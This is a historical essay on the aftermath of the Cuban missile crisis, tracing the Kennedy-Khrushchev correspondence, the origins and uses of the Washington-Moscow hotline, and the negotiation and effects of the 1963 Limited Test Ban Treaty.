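The letters were less warm in November. On the 14th, in a letter about the bombers, Khrushchev complained that he had removed his missiles but the blockade and the American flights over Cuba continued. He also wrote that the defeat of the most warlike candidates in the recent American elections showed voters were beginning to fear where the arms race would lead. Kennedy replied the next day that Khrushchev had not met his commitments either. He was reasonably sure that 42 missiles had left Cuba, but Castro had refused to let United Nations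 inspectors confirm that none remained. Kennedy added that in the last days of October he had held back orders for more forceful action "right to the limit of possibility."

Khrushchev soon described the crisis as a shared success. In a New Year message of 30 December 1962, he and Leonid Brezhnev, then the Soviet head of state, wrote that both sides had been sensible and compromised, and that the world now expected them to prevent new crises.

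These letters were also part of a negotiation, and parts of them were untrue. On 26 October Khrushchev still insisted that the missiles in Cuba were purely defensive. Having just backed down, he also had good reason to call the result a compromise. But both he and Kennedy wrote of losing control of events, and Khrushchev did so in private as well as in public. Neither wrote that he now thought the arms race was a mistake. Their governments had been discussing most of the measures they had in mind before the crisis, so the crisis may have made these more urgent without changing what either side wanted.

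### How likely was a war?

According to his speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy later put the odds that the Soviet Union would go to war at between one in three and even. He had formed this impression during the crisis and gave no calculation for it. Bundy, who sat through the meetings with Kennedy, wrote in 1988 that the risk of nuclear war might have been as high as one in a hundred. He thought the risk was low mainly because both leaders were determined to avoid such a war.

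The two figures measure different things, since a war might not have become nuclear. But that would explain the whole gap only if a war between the two countries would almost certainly have stayed non-nuclear, which is hard to believe because Soviet forces in Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons to use against an invasion.

Khrushchev told a visiting diplomat that "this time we really were on the verge of war", though he also needed to justify his retreat to his allies. His son Sergei, in *How My Father and President Kennedy Saved The World* (2002), counts Cuba as one of three times when the Cold War came close to a nuclear clash, along with Korea and Vietnam. Sherwin thinks nuclear war was "merely a stumble away" in 1962, and that avoiding it required good luck.

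Neither Kennedy nor Bundy knew about B-59 or the battlefield warheads when he made his estimate, and both discoveries suggest that Bundy's figure was too low. On the other hand, people repeatedly chose restraint. Kennedy refused to bomb the missile site, Khrushchev gave up his missiles, and Arkhipov apparently calmed his captain. A risk of several percent seems plausible, but nobody has a good way to check it. The two leaders' beliefs about the risk matter more than the true risk for explaining what happened in 1963, and Kennedy believed the risk had been very high.

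### The opposite lessons

Many Americans concluded that firmness had worked. Kennedy had kept the deal over Turkey secret, so the public saw Khrushchev retreat in return for little more than a promise not to invade Cuba. Kennedy also planted false stories that Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations, had wanted "another Munich". Stevenson had in fact suggested early on that missile bases anywhere should be negotiable. Early histories drew on interviews with members of the ExComm and presented the crisis as a model of skilful management. Sherwin thinks that Robert Kennedy's memoir, *Thirteen Days* (1969), has kept that view alive. Soviet ships turned back when they were still more than 500 nautical miles from the blockade line, though in a popular version of the story they reached the line before backing down.

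Others credited America's large lead in nuclear weapons. Douglas Dillon and Paul Nitze, both members of the ExComm, later said this lead had made them confident that Khrushchev would give way. If they were right, the United States should have tried to stay ahead after 1962 rather than accept a limit on the arms race. In a joint statement in 1982, six of their former colleagues, including McNamara and Bundy, argued instead that the United States had prevailed because of its stronger conventional forces around Cuba, and that its nuclear superiority had hardly mattered. Kennedy's behaviour fits this view better, since McNamara later said that Kennedy had chosen the blockade for fear that even one warhead might reach an American city.

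Some Soviet officials agreed with Dillon and Nitze that superiority was important, and decided that their country must never be so far behind again. According to American recollections, Vasily Kuznetsov, the deputy foreign minister whom Khrushchev had sent to New York for the talks, told his American counterpart that the United States would never be able to do this to the Soviet Union again. The Soviet stockpile grew quickly after 1962, but a country so far behind would probably have kept building anyway. The crisis may have strengthened the case for programmes that the Soviet military already wanted.

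Khrushchev's allies were angry for other reasons. Castro had been ready to fight, and Khrushchev had settled the crisis without consulting him. Anastas Mikoyan, a senior Soviet leader, spent much of November in Havana trying to repair the damage. The title of Vladislav Zubok's study of those talks, *Dismayed by the Actions of the Soviet Union* (1995), conveys the mood he found. The Chinese government accused Khrushchev of recklessness for sending the missiles and of surrender for removing them. These charges made it politically risky for him to be seen conceding anything more to Washington, and also gave him a reason to want some visible benefit from better relations with the United States.

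Sherwin argues that the fright of 1962 influenced how both sides behaved for the next 27 years. That is probably too strong, since those years include the war scare of 1983 and most of the growth in the Soviet arsenal. The two men who had been most frightened did not stay in power long. An assassin killed Kennedy in November 1963, and Khrushchev's colleagues removed him eleven months later. Brezhnev, who had signed the New Year message about preventing new crises, took over as party leader and oversaw the Soviet build-up until he died in 1982.

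## Where did the Washington-Moscow hotline come from, and did it work?

The idea for the hotline came before the Cuban missile crisis. People had been proposing such a link for about five years when the two governments agreed to install it, eight months after the crisis. Each government had included a version of it in a draft treaty before any Soviet missiles reached Cuba.

### Before the crisis

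The people who wanted a hotline were mostly worried that a mistake or false alarm could start a war neither side wanted. Two early advocates were Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, and Jess Gorkin, who edited the American magazine *Parade*. According to Simon and Simon's *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (2017), they first suggested the idea to American officials in 1958.

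Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, wrote that accidental war "should not be left to novelists". In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (1960), he argued that a country could improve its own military position by cooperating with a potential enemy. A direct link fits this argument, since an American president is safer if the Soviet leader can quickly explain a stray bomber. Gorkin took the idea to the public in *Parade* in 1960, asking, "Must a world be lost for the want of a telephone call?" (quoted in the magazine Coffee or Die). That year he also put the idea to Khrushchev and to Kennedy, then running for president, and both were interested.

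Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, recommended proposing a direct telephone line at the Vienna summit of June 1961, but the Americans did not raise it there. According to the official American introduction to the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), the United States proposed "rapid and reliable communications" among heads of government and with the head of the United Nations on 18 April 1962, at the disarmament talks in Geneva. The Soviet draft treaty of that March had nothing similar, but in July the Soviet Union added a proposal for better communications between leaders.

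By the summer of 1962, both governments favoured a link between Washington and Moscow. But each had proposed it as part of a treaty on general and complete disarmament, which they were unlikely to agree on, and the Soviet Union would not separate the link from the rest of its programme.

### What the crisis changed

On 12 December 1962, six weeks after Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles, the United States submitted a new paper in Geneva on reducing the risk of accidental war. It again proposed a communications link, this time as one of several measures that governments could adopt separately. The Soviet Union accepted the link on 5 April 1963 (Miller 2020, *Nuclear Hotlines*). Negotiators signed a memorandum establishing it on 20 June, and it went into service on 30 August.

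The crisis seems to have changed the two governments' opinion of a link less than their willingness to agree on one without waiting for a larger treaty. The slow messages of October 1962 had given them a good reason to act sooner. They might well have set up a link eventually without the crisis, but probably not in 1963.

The Foreign Service Journal (2013) gives the Cuban missile crisis a larger role in the hotline's origin, saying that Schelling won over Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of policy planning, soon afterward. But the American proposal of April 1962 shows that the government had adopted the idea before the crisis, even if Rostow was not yet persuaded.

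*Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline* (Simon and Simon, 2020) argues that the Cuban missile crisis also created a need for a channel leaders could trust. Khrushchev had used the existing channels to give Kennedy false assurances that he would not put missiles in Cuba. This may have made a new channel more attractive, but a leader could lie just as easily by teleprinter. The American paper of December 1962 was about speed, reliability and mistaken assessments.

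### How the link worked

The main circuit was a telegraph cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. It could carry messages in both directions at once. A radio circuit through Tangier, in Morocco, carried technical messages and served as a backup.

Washington wrote in English and Moscow in Russian, and the receiving side translated. Each government therefore gave the other four sets of teleprinters that printed in the sender's alphabet. The United States also sold the Soviet Union four sets of encoding equipment. Each side prepared the coding tapes for the messages it would send and delivered copies through the other's embassy. The system used each stretch of tape only once, so neither government had to reveal the codes it used elsewhere.

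When the Soviet Union accepted the link, Time magazine reported that Kennedy preferred text because he feared that a few heated words on the telephone might lead to war. Text was also appealing because it was slower, which left more time than a telephone call to correct a bad translation or think about a reply.

The memorandum required each government to keep its own end working and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. It said the link was for "time of emergency" but did not define an emergency or oblige anyone to send or answer a message. The White House (1963) called the agreement "a limited but practical step forward in arms control and disarmament".

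### The Six-Day War

For almost four years, until June 1967, the leaders used the hotline only to exchange New Year's greetings, according to The Liberty Incident, a website about an attack on an American ship that year. The American terminal was in the Pentagon, and McNamara, still secretary of defense, had the line extended to the White House only after the first urgent message arrived.

That message came on 5 June 1967, when Israel went to war with Egypt, Syria and Jordan. The Soviet Union armed Egypt and Syria, and the United States supported Israel. Tension had been rising for three weeks, but neither government had used the hotline to try to prevent the war. Over the next six days the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged 19 messages, and the Americans also used the line to resend a telegram from Rusk.

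In his first message, Kosygin called for an end to the fighting and asked Johnson to restrain Israel. In the *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, Johnson replied that all great states had a duty to bring the conflict to "a speedy end". Simon and Simon argued in 2017 that Soviet officials had probably drafted Kosygin's message before the war and sent it to gain time for their allies. The message contained nothing urgent and mentioned only Israel and Egypt, though Syria and Jordan had been fighting for hours. Kosygin had also inspected the equipment beforehand and remarked that the line might soon be needed. But in a 2020 article, they treated the same message as an attempt to establish trust in the exchange. If the same scholars can read it both ways, the wording of a hotline message is weak evidence of what its sender intended.

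The line was more clearly useful on 6 June. Soviet newspapers were repeating Egyptian claims that American planes had joined the Israeli attack, and American complaints through ordinary channels had achieved little. Johnson told Kosygin to check the facts, since "you know where our carriers are". Soviet officials checked with the crews of their ships in the Mediterranean, who had seen no American planes taking part, and the accusation disappeared from the Soviet press. But Kosygin did not tell Johnson the result, and Johnson was still complaining about the claims the next day.

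On 8 June Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship. American forces were about to move towards a war zone, and Soviet commanders could have thought the Americans were joining the war. Johnson used the hotline to explain that they were only going to investigate. Kosygin first heard of the attack from this message. He passed the explanation on to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. This use of the hotline was very close to what its designers had in mind.

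Two days later, with Israel advancing into Syria despite a ceasefire, Kosygin used the line to warn that the Soviet Union might take "an independent decision", including military action. He wrote that this could lead to a superpower clash and "a grave catastrophe". Johnson replied calmly that Israel seemed to be stopping, but he ordered the US Sixth Fleet towards the Syrian coast. The two men exchanged six messages in a little over three hours, and the fighting ended that day.

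Miller concludes that the hotline "intensified the crisis" at this point. Simon and Simon also think Kosygin made the situation more dangerous, and that it ended well mainly because the Americans stayed calm. The historians Isabella Ginor and Gideon Remez disagree. In the History News Network, Remez describes the threat as a successful deterrent that stopped the Israeli advance. But Israel had captured the Golan Heights by then, which may have been reason enough to stop.

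Kosygin could have made his threat without the hotline. The evening before, the Soviet government had publicly promised to help the Arab states if Israel did not withdraw. The hotline let Johnson answer a specific warning privately and within the hour, so Kosygin could drop it without a public retreat. The line probably made 10 June safer, but only because Johnson chose to use it that way.

Fast communication also left less time to gather information. A Soviet intelligence officer, Boris Sedov, had orders to find out informally how the United States would react if Soviet forces intervened. By the time he had lunch with his American contact, events had moved on. If the morning's exchange had gone badly, the Soviet leaders would have had to decide without his report.

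### Was the hotline mainly a symbol?

By the late 1960s, ordinary diplomatic communications were becoming as fast as the hotline. Simon and Simon therefore argue that the hotline has mattered mostly as a symbol. In their view, a leader who uses it invites the other leader to act as if the two trusted each other until the crisis ends.

The record of 1967 only partly supports this view. The effect of Johnson's complaint about the Soviet press fits it well, because the same complaint had carried less weight when diplomats made it. But Kosygin had never believed the accusation, so dropping it took little trust. Speed is enough to explain the *Liberty* exchange. The threat of 10 June is harder to reconcile with the idea of the hotline as a symbol of trust. Simon and Simon reply that trust wears out when an ally's actions do not match a leader's words, as when Israel kept fighting. That may be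 true, but the theory is hard to test because it attributes friendly messages to trust and hostile ones to its loss.

The hotline did show that a message came from the leader personally and that he considered it urgent. This made both reassurances and threats more convincing.

### Later uses

During the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, the Americans used the line to push Moscow. Miller quotes the memoirs of Henry Kissinger, then President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, who recalled sending a hotline message "to keep up the pressure".

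The next Arab-Israeli war, in October 1973, produced a more serious confrontation. Nixon and Brezhnev sent each other 30 messages that month, but only eight went over the hotline. Five of those were sent on 23 October, when Brezhnev complained that Israel had broken a ceasefire and Nixon promised to enforce it. On 24 October Brezhnev threatened to send Soviet troops to the region alone if the Americans would not join him, and the United States raised the alert level of its forces. Neither leader used the hotline that day. Brezhnev next used it late on 26 October, when the ceasefire was already taking hold. The hotline may have helped repair relations, but it had little to do with how the most dangerous day ended.

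President Jimmy Carter used the line more freely. *Emotion norm violations in small communities* (Simon and Simon, 2024) examines the six exchanges he began with Brezhnev.

| Date | Subject of Carter's message | Brezhnev's response |
|---|---|---|
| March 1977 | Talks on limiting long-range weapons | Replied through ordinary channels |
| October 1978 | Civil war in Lebanon | Offered to cooperate |
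| February 1979 | China's attack on Vietnam | Told Carter to address his appeal to China |
| September 1979 | Soviet brigade in Cuba | Refused to withdraw it |
| December 1979 | Soviet invasion of Afghanistan | Rejected Carter's demand to withdraw |
| December 1980 | Possible Soviet intervention in Poland | Did not reply |

Carter's first message alarmed the Soviet government because there was no emergency, and Soviet officials privately asked him not to use the line that way again. By the end of 1979, Carter and Brezhnev were using it to quarrel. Carter's message about Afghanistan was the sharpest of his presidency, and Brezhnev replied with sarcastic advice. Carter then said on television that Brezhnev's answer was false. The three exchanges in 1979 didn't change either side's policy or lead to a military confrontation between them.

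A leader who often receives complaints on an emergency line may take the next message less seriously. Simon and Simon think Brezhnev kept answering until late 1980 mainly to preserve the line for a real crisis.

### What the two sides gave up

Like other confidence-building measures, the hotline left every weapon in place. It needed no verification, because operators could test it by sending a message, and neither side could gain a lead by cheating on it. It also caused little political trouble, though the Republican Party's 1964 platform attacked Kennedy for opening a hotline with an enemy before opening one with an ally.

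The hotline required so little of the two governments that it is a weak test of whether fear can make rivals hold back. Fear seems to have made them agree sooner to something they already wanted.

Since the link threatened no one's position, the two governments kept improving it even when relations were bad. An agreement of September 1971 added satellite circuits, which came into service in 1978. A second agreement signed the same day listed some situations in which the two sides would use the line, such as missile launches that the other might misread. An agreement of July 1984 added fax machines, which were faster than teleprinters. They could also send maps and charts, according to the official introduction to the *Agreement to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984). Since January 2008 the leaders' messages have gone by secure email.

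Schelling wanted rivals to be able to communicate during a nuclear war as well as before one, so that they could limit or stop it. But the strategist Desmond Ball, whom Miller cites, concluded in 1991 that even the improved hotline would probably not survive a large nuclear exchange.

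## Why did the 1963 treaty ban every kind of nuclear test except underground ones?

The Limited Test Ban Treaty went further than the hotline because it made both governments stop some of their nuclear testing. It left underground tests legal because the United States would not ban them without visits by foreign inspectors, and the Soviet Union would not accept as many visits as the Americans wanted. Both the public campaign against testing and the dispute over inspections began years before the Cuban missile crisis.

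### Fallout and public alarm

On 28 February 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific, in a test code-named Castle Bravo. The testers expected about 8 megatons and got 15. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents, includes a military analysis from that May. The analysis found that a bomb of this size contaminated about 5,000 square miles heavily enough to endanger human life. Fallout from Bravo reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and contributed to the death of one of its crew.

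Much of the worry was about strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions that the body absorbs in much the same way as calcium. It settles on grass, passes into cows' milk and collects in children's bones and teeth. Researchers in St. Louis began collecting baby teeth in the late 1950s to measure it, and their first results, in 1961, showed that the level was rising. They later found that children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950.

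The Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that made American nuclear weapons, denied that atmospheric tests harmed anyone's health, although its internal studies raised questions about strontium-90 in food. A US government study completed in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. Scientists still disagree about the effects of such low doses of radiation.

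Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric tests, and opposition spread around the world. Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1952 and 1956, strongly supported a test ban. President Dwight Eisenhower was sympathetic. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his National Security Council in May 1954. But Lewis Strauss, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission, and senior Pentagon officials argued that the United States needed tests to stay ahead, and for four years Eisenhower did not overrule them. By April 1958 his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, feared that the country could lose allies such as Japan, West Germany and Britain if it refused all arms control.

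This pressure came from radioactive fallout that people could measure in their children's teeth, not from any close call, and it reached the American government through voters and allies.

### A halt without a treaty

At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its nuclear tests. Before deciding how to respond, Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, arranged with Khrushchev for scientists from both sides to study whether anyone could verify a ban. The scientists met in Geneva that summer and concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when inspectors should visit a suspicious site.

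Eisenhower offered a one-year halt to testing on 22 August, the day after the scientists finished their report. All three nuclear powers hurried through more tests in September and October. Talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October, and a moratorium began.

The testing moratorium lasted almost three years, with no treaty and no inspectors. In the spring of 1960 the negotiators came close to a treaty that would have banned all tests except small underground ones, which a new moratorium would have covered. They left the number of inspections and the length of the new moratorium to be settled at a summit in Paris that May. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Soviet territory, which ended any chance of agreement at the summit.

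The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin. It broke no binding promise, because Eisenhower had declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was also free to resume. Kennedy was still angry. He ordered underground tests, which began within two weeks, and atmospheric tests, which began the following April. "What choice did we have?" he asked Stevenson, by then his ambassador to the United Nations. Both countries' armed forces had been pressing their leaders to test again. Together the two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

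The collapse made American officials unwilling to rely on another informal promise. The United States opposed every later proposal to suspend underground tests without a formal agreement, according to ACDA's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (1968), an official history by the agency that handled the negotiations. A formal agreement needed verification, the issue that had stalled the talks from the start.

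### Why underground tests were hard to detect

An explosion in the open air produces several kinds of evidence that instruments outside the country can detect. Aircraft can collect radioactive debris carried by the wind. The blast also produces a flash of light, a pulse of radio energy, and a very deep sound wave that travels thousands of miles. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, American acoustic sensors identified the first explosion almost at once.

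Rock contains most of the debris from an underground explosion and hides the flash. That leaves the seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, while an earthquake is a slip along a fault, which pushes in some directions and pulls in others. Seismologists can see this difference in a strong signal, but the background trembling of the ground may hide it in a weak signal recorded far away. Weak earthquakes are also much more common than strong ones.

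New American data made underground tests look harder to monitor than they were. Underground tests in late 1958 suggested that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had thought. Air Force analysts also raised their estimate of how many small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union. In July 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, told him that the Soviet Union had about 1,715 seismic events a year as strong as a half-kiloton explosion. Unless inspectors visited all of them, he said, there was almost no chance of catching even one of a series of tests below five kilotons. Eisenhower concluded that controlling underground testing seemed impossible.

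The earthquake estimate was much too high. Soviet scientists had rightly challenged it, but the American work was so secret that it took several years for a re-examination to find the error. By July 1962 Project Vela, a Pentagon research programme, had shown that small earthquakes that could be mistaken for nuclear tests were less common than the Americans had believed. The Soviet government then argued that inspections were unnecessary, which went beyond what the new data showed.

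A country could also try to muffle its tests. In an ordinary underground test the bomb is packed tightly against the rock. If it explodes in the middle of a large cavity instead, much less of the shock passes into the ground, an effect called decoupling. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the Air Force, calculated that decoupling might weaken the signal by a factor of about 200, so that a 100-kiloton test would look like a half-kiloton one. But a panel led by the physicist Robert Bacher estimated that a 10-kiloton test would need a cavity of about a million cubic metres, the volume of a cube 100 metres on each side, which would cost $2 million to $4 million to dig. Bacher doubted that anyone would do this, but his panel could not fault the theory.

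Inspections could be useful even if they covered only some suspicious events. In 1960 American officials settled on inspecting about 20 percent of the unidentified events above a certain size, or about 20 a year. If inspectors chose at random and always recognized a test site, they would have a one-in-five chance of discovering a single secret test. They would have about a two-in-three chance of discovering at least one in a series of five, since the chance of missing all five would be 0.8^5, or about 0.33. In practice inspectors could easily miss a test deep underground, but intelligence could help them choose where to look. Christian Herter, who succeeded Dulles, thought a reasonable chance of detection would deter cheating, but conservative senators wanted near-certainty, which no number of visits could provide.

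### From twenty inspections to none

On 27 August 1962 the United States and Britain presented two draft treaties. One would have banned all nuclear tests, including underground ones, and left the number of inspections open. The other, a fallback, exempted underground tests. The Soviet Union quickly rejected both. Seven weeks later an American plane photographed the missiles in Cuba.

The crisis brought the two sides back to the comprehensive ban. On 27 October Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that settling the crisis could "make it easier to reach agreement on banning nuclear weapons tests" (quoted in *Scientific Federal Agencies & the United States Negotiation*, 2017, a student's study of the treaty). In December he accepted inspection in principle and offered two or three visits a year. He was also willing to have three automatic seismic stations, sealed "black boxes", on each nuclear power's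 territory.

| Date | What the West wanted each year | What the Soviet Union offered |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 inspections | 3 |
| Late 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 to January 1963 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| 1 April 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| 15 July 1963 | Inspection in principle, with no number | None |

Khrushchev's offer returned to the Soviet position of 1960, but he believed, or said he believed, that it would settle the matter. He claimed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, on 30 October that Washington would accept two to four inspections. Dean denied it, and his interpreter supported him, but no American record of the conversation exists. When Kennedy's negotiators asked in January for eight to ten, Khrushchev felt that the Americans had increased their demand after he had accepted it.

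The gap was smaller in private, because Kennedy had authorized William Foster, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, to settle for five inspections. The lower figure made no difference, because the Soviet negotiators would not discuss any number above three. The two sides also disagreed about how inspections should work.

Khrushchev told the British ambassador in March 1963 that he "would add not a single one", and that the Western scientists who wanted inspections were trying to bring spies into the country. He had some grounds for suspicion. A few months earlier, his security service had caught Oleg Penkovsky, a military intelligence officer who had been giving the West secrets about Soviet forces. Eisenhower had also seen inspection as a way to get "qualified observers" into Soviet society. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the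 Soviet Union was. Secrecy had military value because the Soviet Union was far behind in warheads.

Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor, helped keep Kennedy and Khrushchev in touch. Starting in late 1962, he met Khrushchev secretly several times to try to resolve the dispute over the number of inspections. By Cousins's account, Khrushchev complained that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three inspections and that the American reply had made him look foolish. Cousins also contributed some of the language of Kennedy's speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963.

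In that speech Kennedy called for reducing Cold War tensions and announced that American, British and Soviet representatives would meet in Moscow to discuss a test ban. He also promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The Soviet Union could check for itself whether the United States kept this promise, and Kennedy made it when Khrushchev had agreed only to talks in return. Khrushchev called the speech the best by an American president since Roosevelt.

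On 2 July, in East Berlin, Khrushchev called for a limited ban of the kind he had rejected until that spring, along with a non-aggression pact between the two military alliances. The Moscow talks opened on 15 July, with W. Averell Harriman representing the United States and Lord Hailsham Britain. That day Khrushchev withdrew even the two or three inspections he had offered, according to Harriman's cable in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting. Harriman and Hailsham offered safeguards against spying, which Khrushchev compared to a cat's promise not to eat mice. They said that they still preferred a comprehensive ban but would accept a limited one without inspection as a first step.

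Settling the rest took ten days. Harriman and Hailsham put off the non-aggression pact by saying they would have to consult their allies. The hardest remaining question was when a country could leave the treaty. Kennedy needed a withdrawal clause to win over the Senate, mainly in case China began a large testing programme. But the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, objected to any mention of nuclear explosions as grounds for withdrawal, possibly because it would look as if Washington was pressing Moscow to act against China. The negotiators agreed to refer to "extraordinary events" instead.

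### What the treaty allowed

The three governments signed the treaty on 5 August 1963. Its text, reproduced in Teaching American History's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* (1963), bans any nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water, including explosions for peaceful purposes. It permits an underground explosion only if no radioactive debris leaves the country that carries it out. The treaty has no time limit, but a party can withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have put its supreme interests at risk. Any amendment needs the consent of all three original parties. The treaty created no inspectorate, so each party relies on its own instruments to detect cheating.

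Kennedy still needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve the treaty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff could have defeated it by testifying against it, and they disliked test bans. In April they had written that only an energetic testing programme "in all environments" could achieve or maintain American superiority in nuclear weapons. They were more open to a limited ban than to a comprehensive one, and in August they supported the treaty in return for conditions that became known as safeguards. These required the government to keep testing underground, maintain strong weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests and improve its ability to detect foreign tests.

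Kennedy got his limit on testing partly by promising the military a vigorous testing programme and continued readiness for atmospheric tests. To stay ready, the government maintained ships, aircraft, laboratories and staff until 1993, at a total cost of $1.6 billion to $3 billion. Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped to develop the hydrogen bomb, and the Republican right still opposed the treaty. But the public strongly supported it, and the Senate approved it on 24 September by 80 votes to 19.

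### The ban that failed

In the year after the missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev negotiated over both a full test ban and a limited one that exempted underground tests. Both leaders remembered the danger throughout, but only the limited ban succeeded. If fear had been enough, they should have been able to agree on a number of on-site inspections between three and five. They reached agreement only after leaving out underground tests, the one kind that neither side could reliably detect from outside the other's country. This is good evidence that verification mattered separately from fear.

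The comparison is imperfect because a comprehensive ban, unlike the partial one, would have stopped both sides from testing new warheads at all. Its opponents may therefore have disliked the ban itself as much as the difficulty of checking it. Burr and Montford doubt that a compromise on the number of inspections would have been enough to produce a comprehensive treaty. Kennedy would have needed approval from a Senate in which conservatives of both parties already thought his terms were too weak.

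Events in 1965 help separate the two obstacles. In July, Foster's agency reported that, with better detection techniques, three inspections a year would reveal as much as seven would have in 1963. By that estimate, Khrushchev's old offer would now have met the American requirement. But the Soviet Union no longer accepted any inspections. That spring, it had also rejected an American proposal for technical talks, saying the obstacles were political rather than scientific. The Joint Chiefs concluded that a comprehensive ban would do more military harm than good. They added that a few inspections would make little difference, because an undetected test would not prompt a request for one.

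Better verification did not produce a comprehensive ban once the leaders of 1962 were gone. A comprehensive ban in 1963 probably required better verification, but the issue of verification also gave people who wanted to keep testing a respectable reason to oppose a ban.

### Why the two sides agreed in 1963

The Cuban missile crisis helps explain the treaty's timing. Kennedy and Khrushchev both named a test ban as a next step while the crisis was ending, and within two months Khrushchev revived his offer of inspections. But most of the ideas they discussed predated the crisis. The Americans had proposed some form of limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev kept rejecting one for more than six months after the crisis. If fear alone had moved him, he could have accepted the August 1962 draft that winter. The crisis seems to have made both men more eager to reach some agreement and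 more willing to try again when the first attempt failed.

Fallout explains the content of the treaty much better. The treaty banned tests in the three environments from which debris spreads, and it allowed underground tests only if their debris stayed within the testing country's borders. The preamble lists ending radioactive contamination among the treaty's aims, and Khrushchev thought such a ban met the demands of world opinion. However, public pressure over fallout had limits. People had been alarmed since 1954, and their alarm helped produce a moratorium in 1958, but a government that felt it needed tests could resist the pressure, and both sides tested on a huge scale in 1961 and 1962.

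China gave both governments another reason to act. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and was especially worried about China, which was close to its first test. The Nuclear Museum quotes the historian Richard Rhodes, who says Kennedy stepped up his efforts to restrict testing after the crisis to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In Moscow, Harriman had instructions to find out whether Khrushchev might join the United States in acting against the Chinese programme. Khrushchev showed no interest and argued that China would be more restrained once it had the bomb.

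Khrushchev had a different reason for wanting the treaty, which was his rivalry with China. Soviet and Chinese leaders were competing to lead the communist world, and a Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping was quarrelling with its hosts in Moscow that July. Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted to show the world that China was refusing to cooperate on an emotional issue. At a reception on 24 July, Gromyko's wife told the American ambassador that the treaty would make it possible to "call [Beijing] to account" when it tested. This motive explains why Khrushchev changed his mind in the summer, when the quarrel was at its worst. But the evidence comes mainly from American observers, who were looking for signs of a Soviet split with China.

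The small military sacrifice the treaty required can explain why underground tests stayed legal. Neither side had to give up any weapon or stop designing new ones. McNamara told Kennedy in mid-1962 that a limited ban would let the United States go on testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. He thought even a comprehensive ban would probably favour the United States, because it would freeze an American lead. The Soviet Union had less experience of underground testing, but it had just completed a large series of atmospheric tests. The wish to hinder China's bomb cannot explain why underground tests stayed legal, since a new nuclear power could develop weapons that way.

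The treaty was possible because governments gave up little by signing it, but they had other reasons to sign. Concern about fallout determined most of the treaty's content, and the Cuban missile crisis and the Soviet quarrel with China probably explain its timing. It is hard to say whether the crisis was necessary. Without it, the two sides might have reached the same treaty a few years later, since the draft already existed and the pressure over fallout would have continued.

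### What changed after 1963

The treaty moved testing underground without reducing it very much. The totals below cover each country's whole history of testing.

| Country | Atmosphere, space or under water | Underground |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 215 | 839, including 24 joint tests with Britain |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 496 |

All the tests in the middle column took place before the treaty. The Soviet Union had carried out only two underground tests by then, so it conducted almost 500 after promising to limit its testing. After the treaty, both sides developed new generations of warheads, including small ones for multiple-warhead missiles.

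The treaty succeeded as a public health measure. The United Nations committee on radiation estimates that the average person's yearly dose from test fallout peaked in 1963 at about 0.11 millisieverts, roughly a twentieth of the dose from natural sources. By 1999 it had fallen to about a twentieth of that peak. The treaty did not cause the whole decline, because neither superpower had tested in the atmosphere since the end of 1962. But both had resumed testing after an earlier pause, and the treaty made it much harder to do so again.

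Compliance was good but imperfect. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) documents that underground explosions sometimes leaked radioactive gas and particles across borders. American officials regarded the Soviet leaks as technical violations. The two governments had an informal understanding not to criticize each other in public, presumably because each valued the treaty more than a small propaganda victory.

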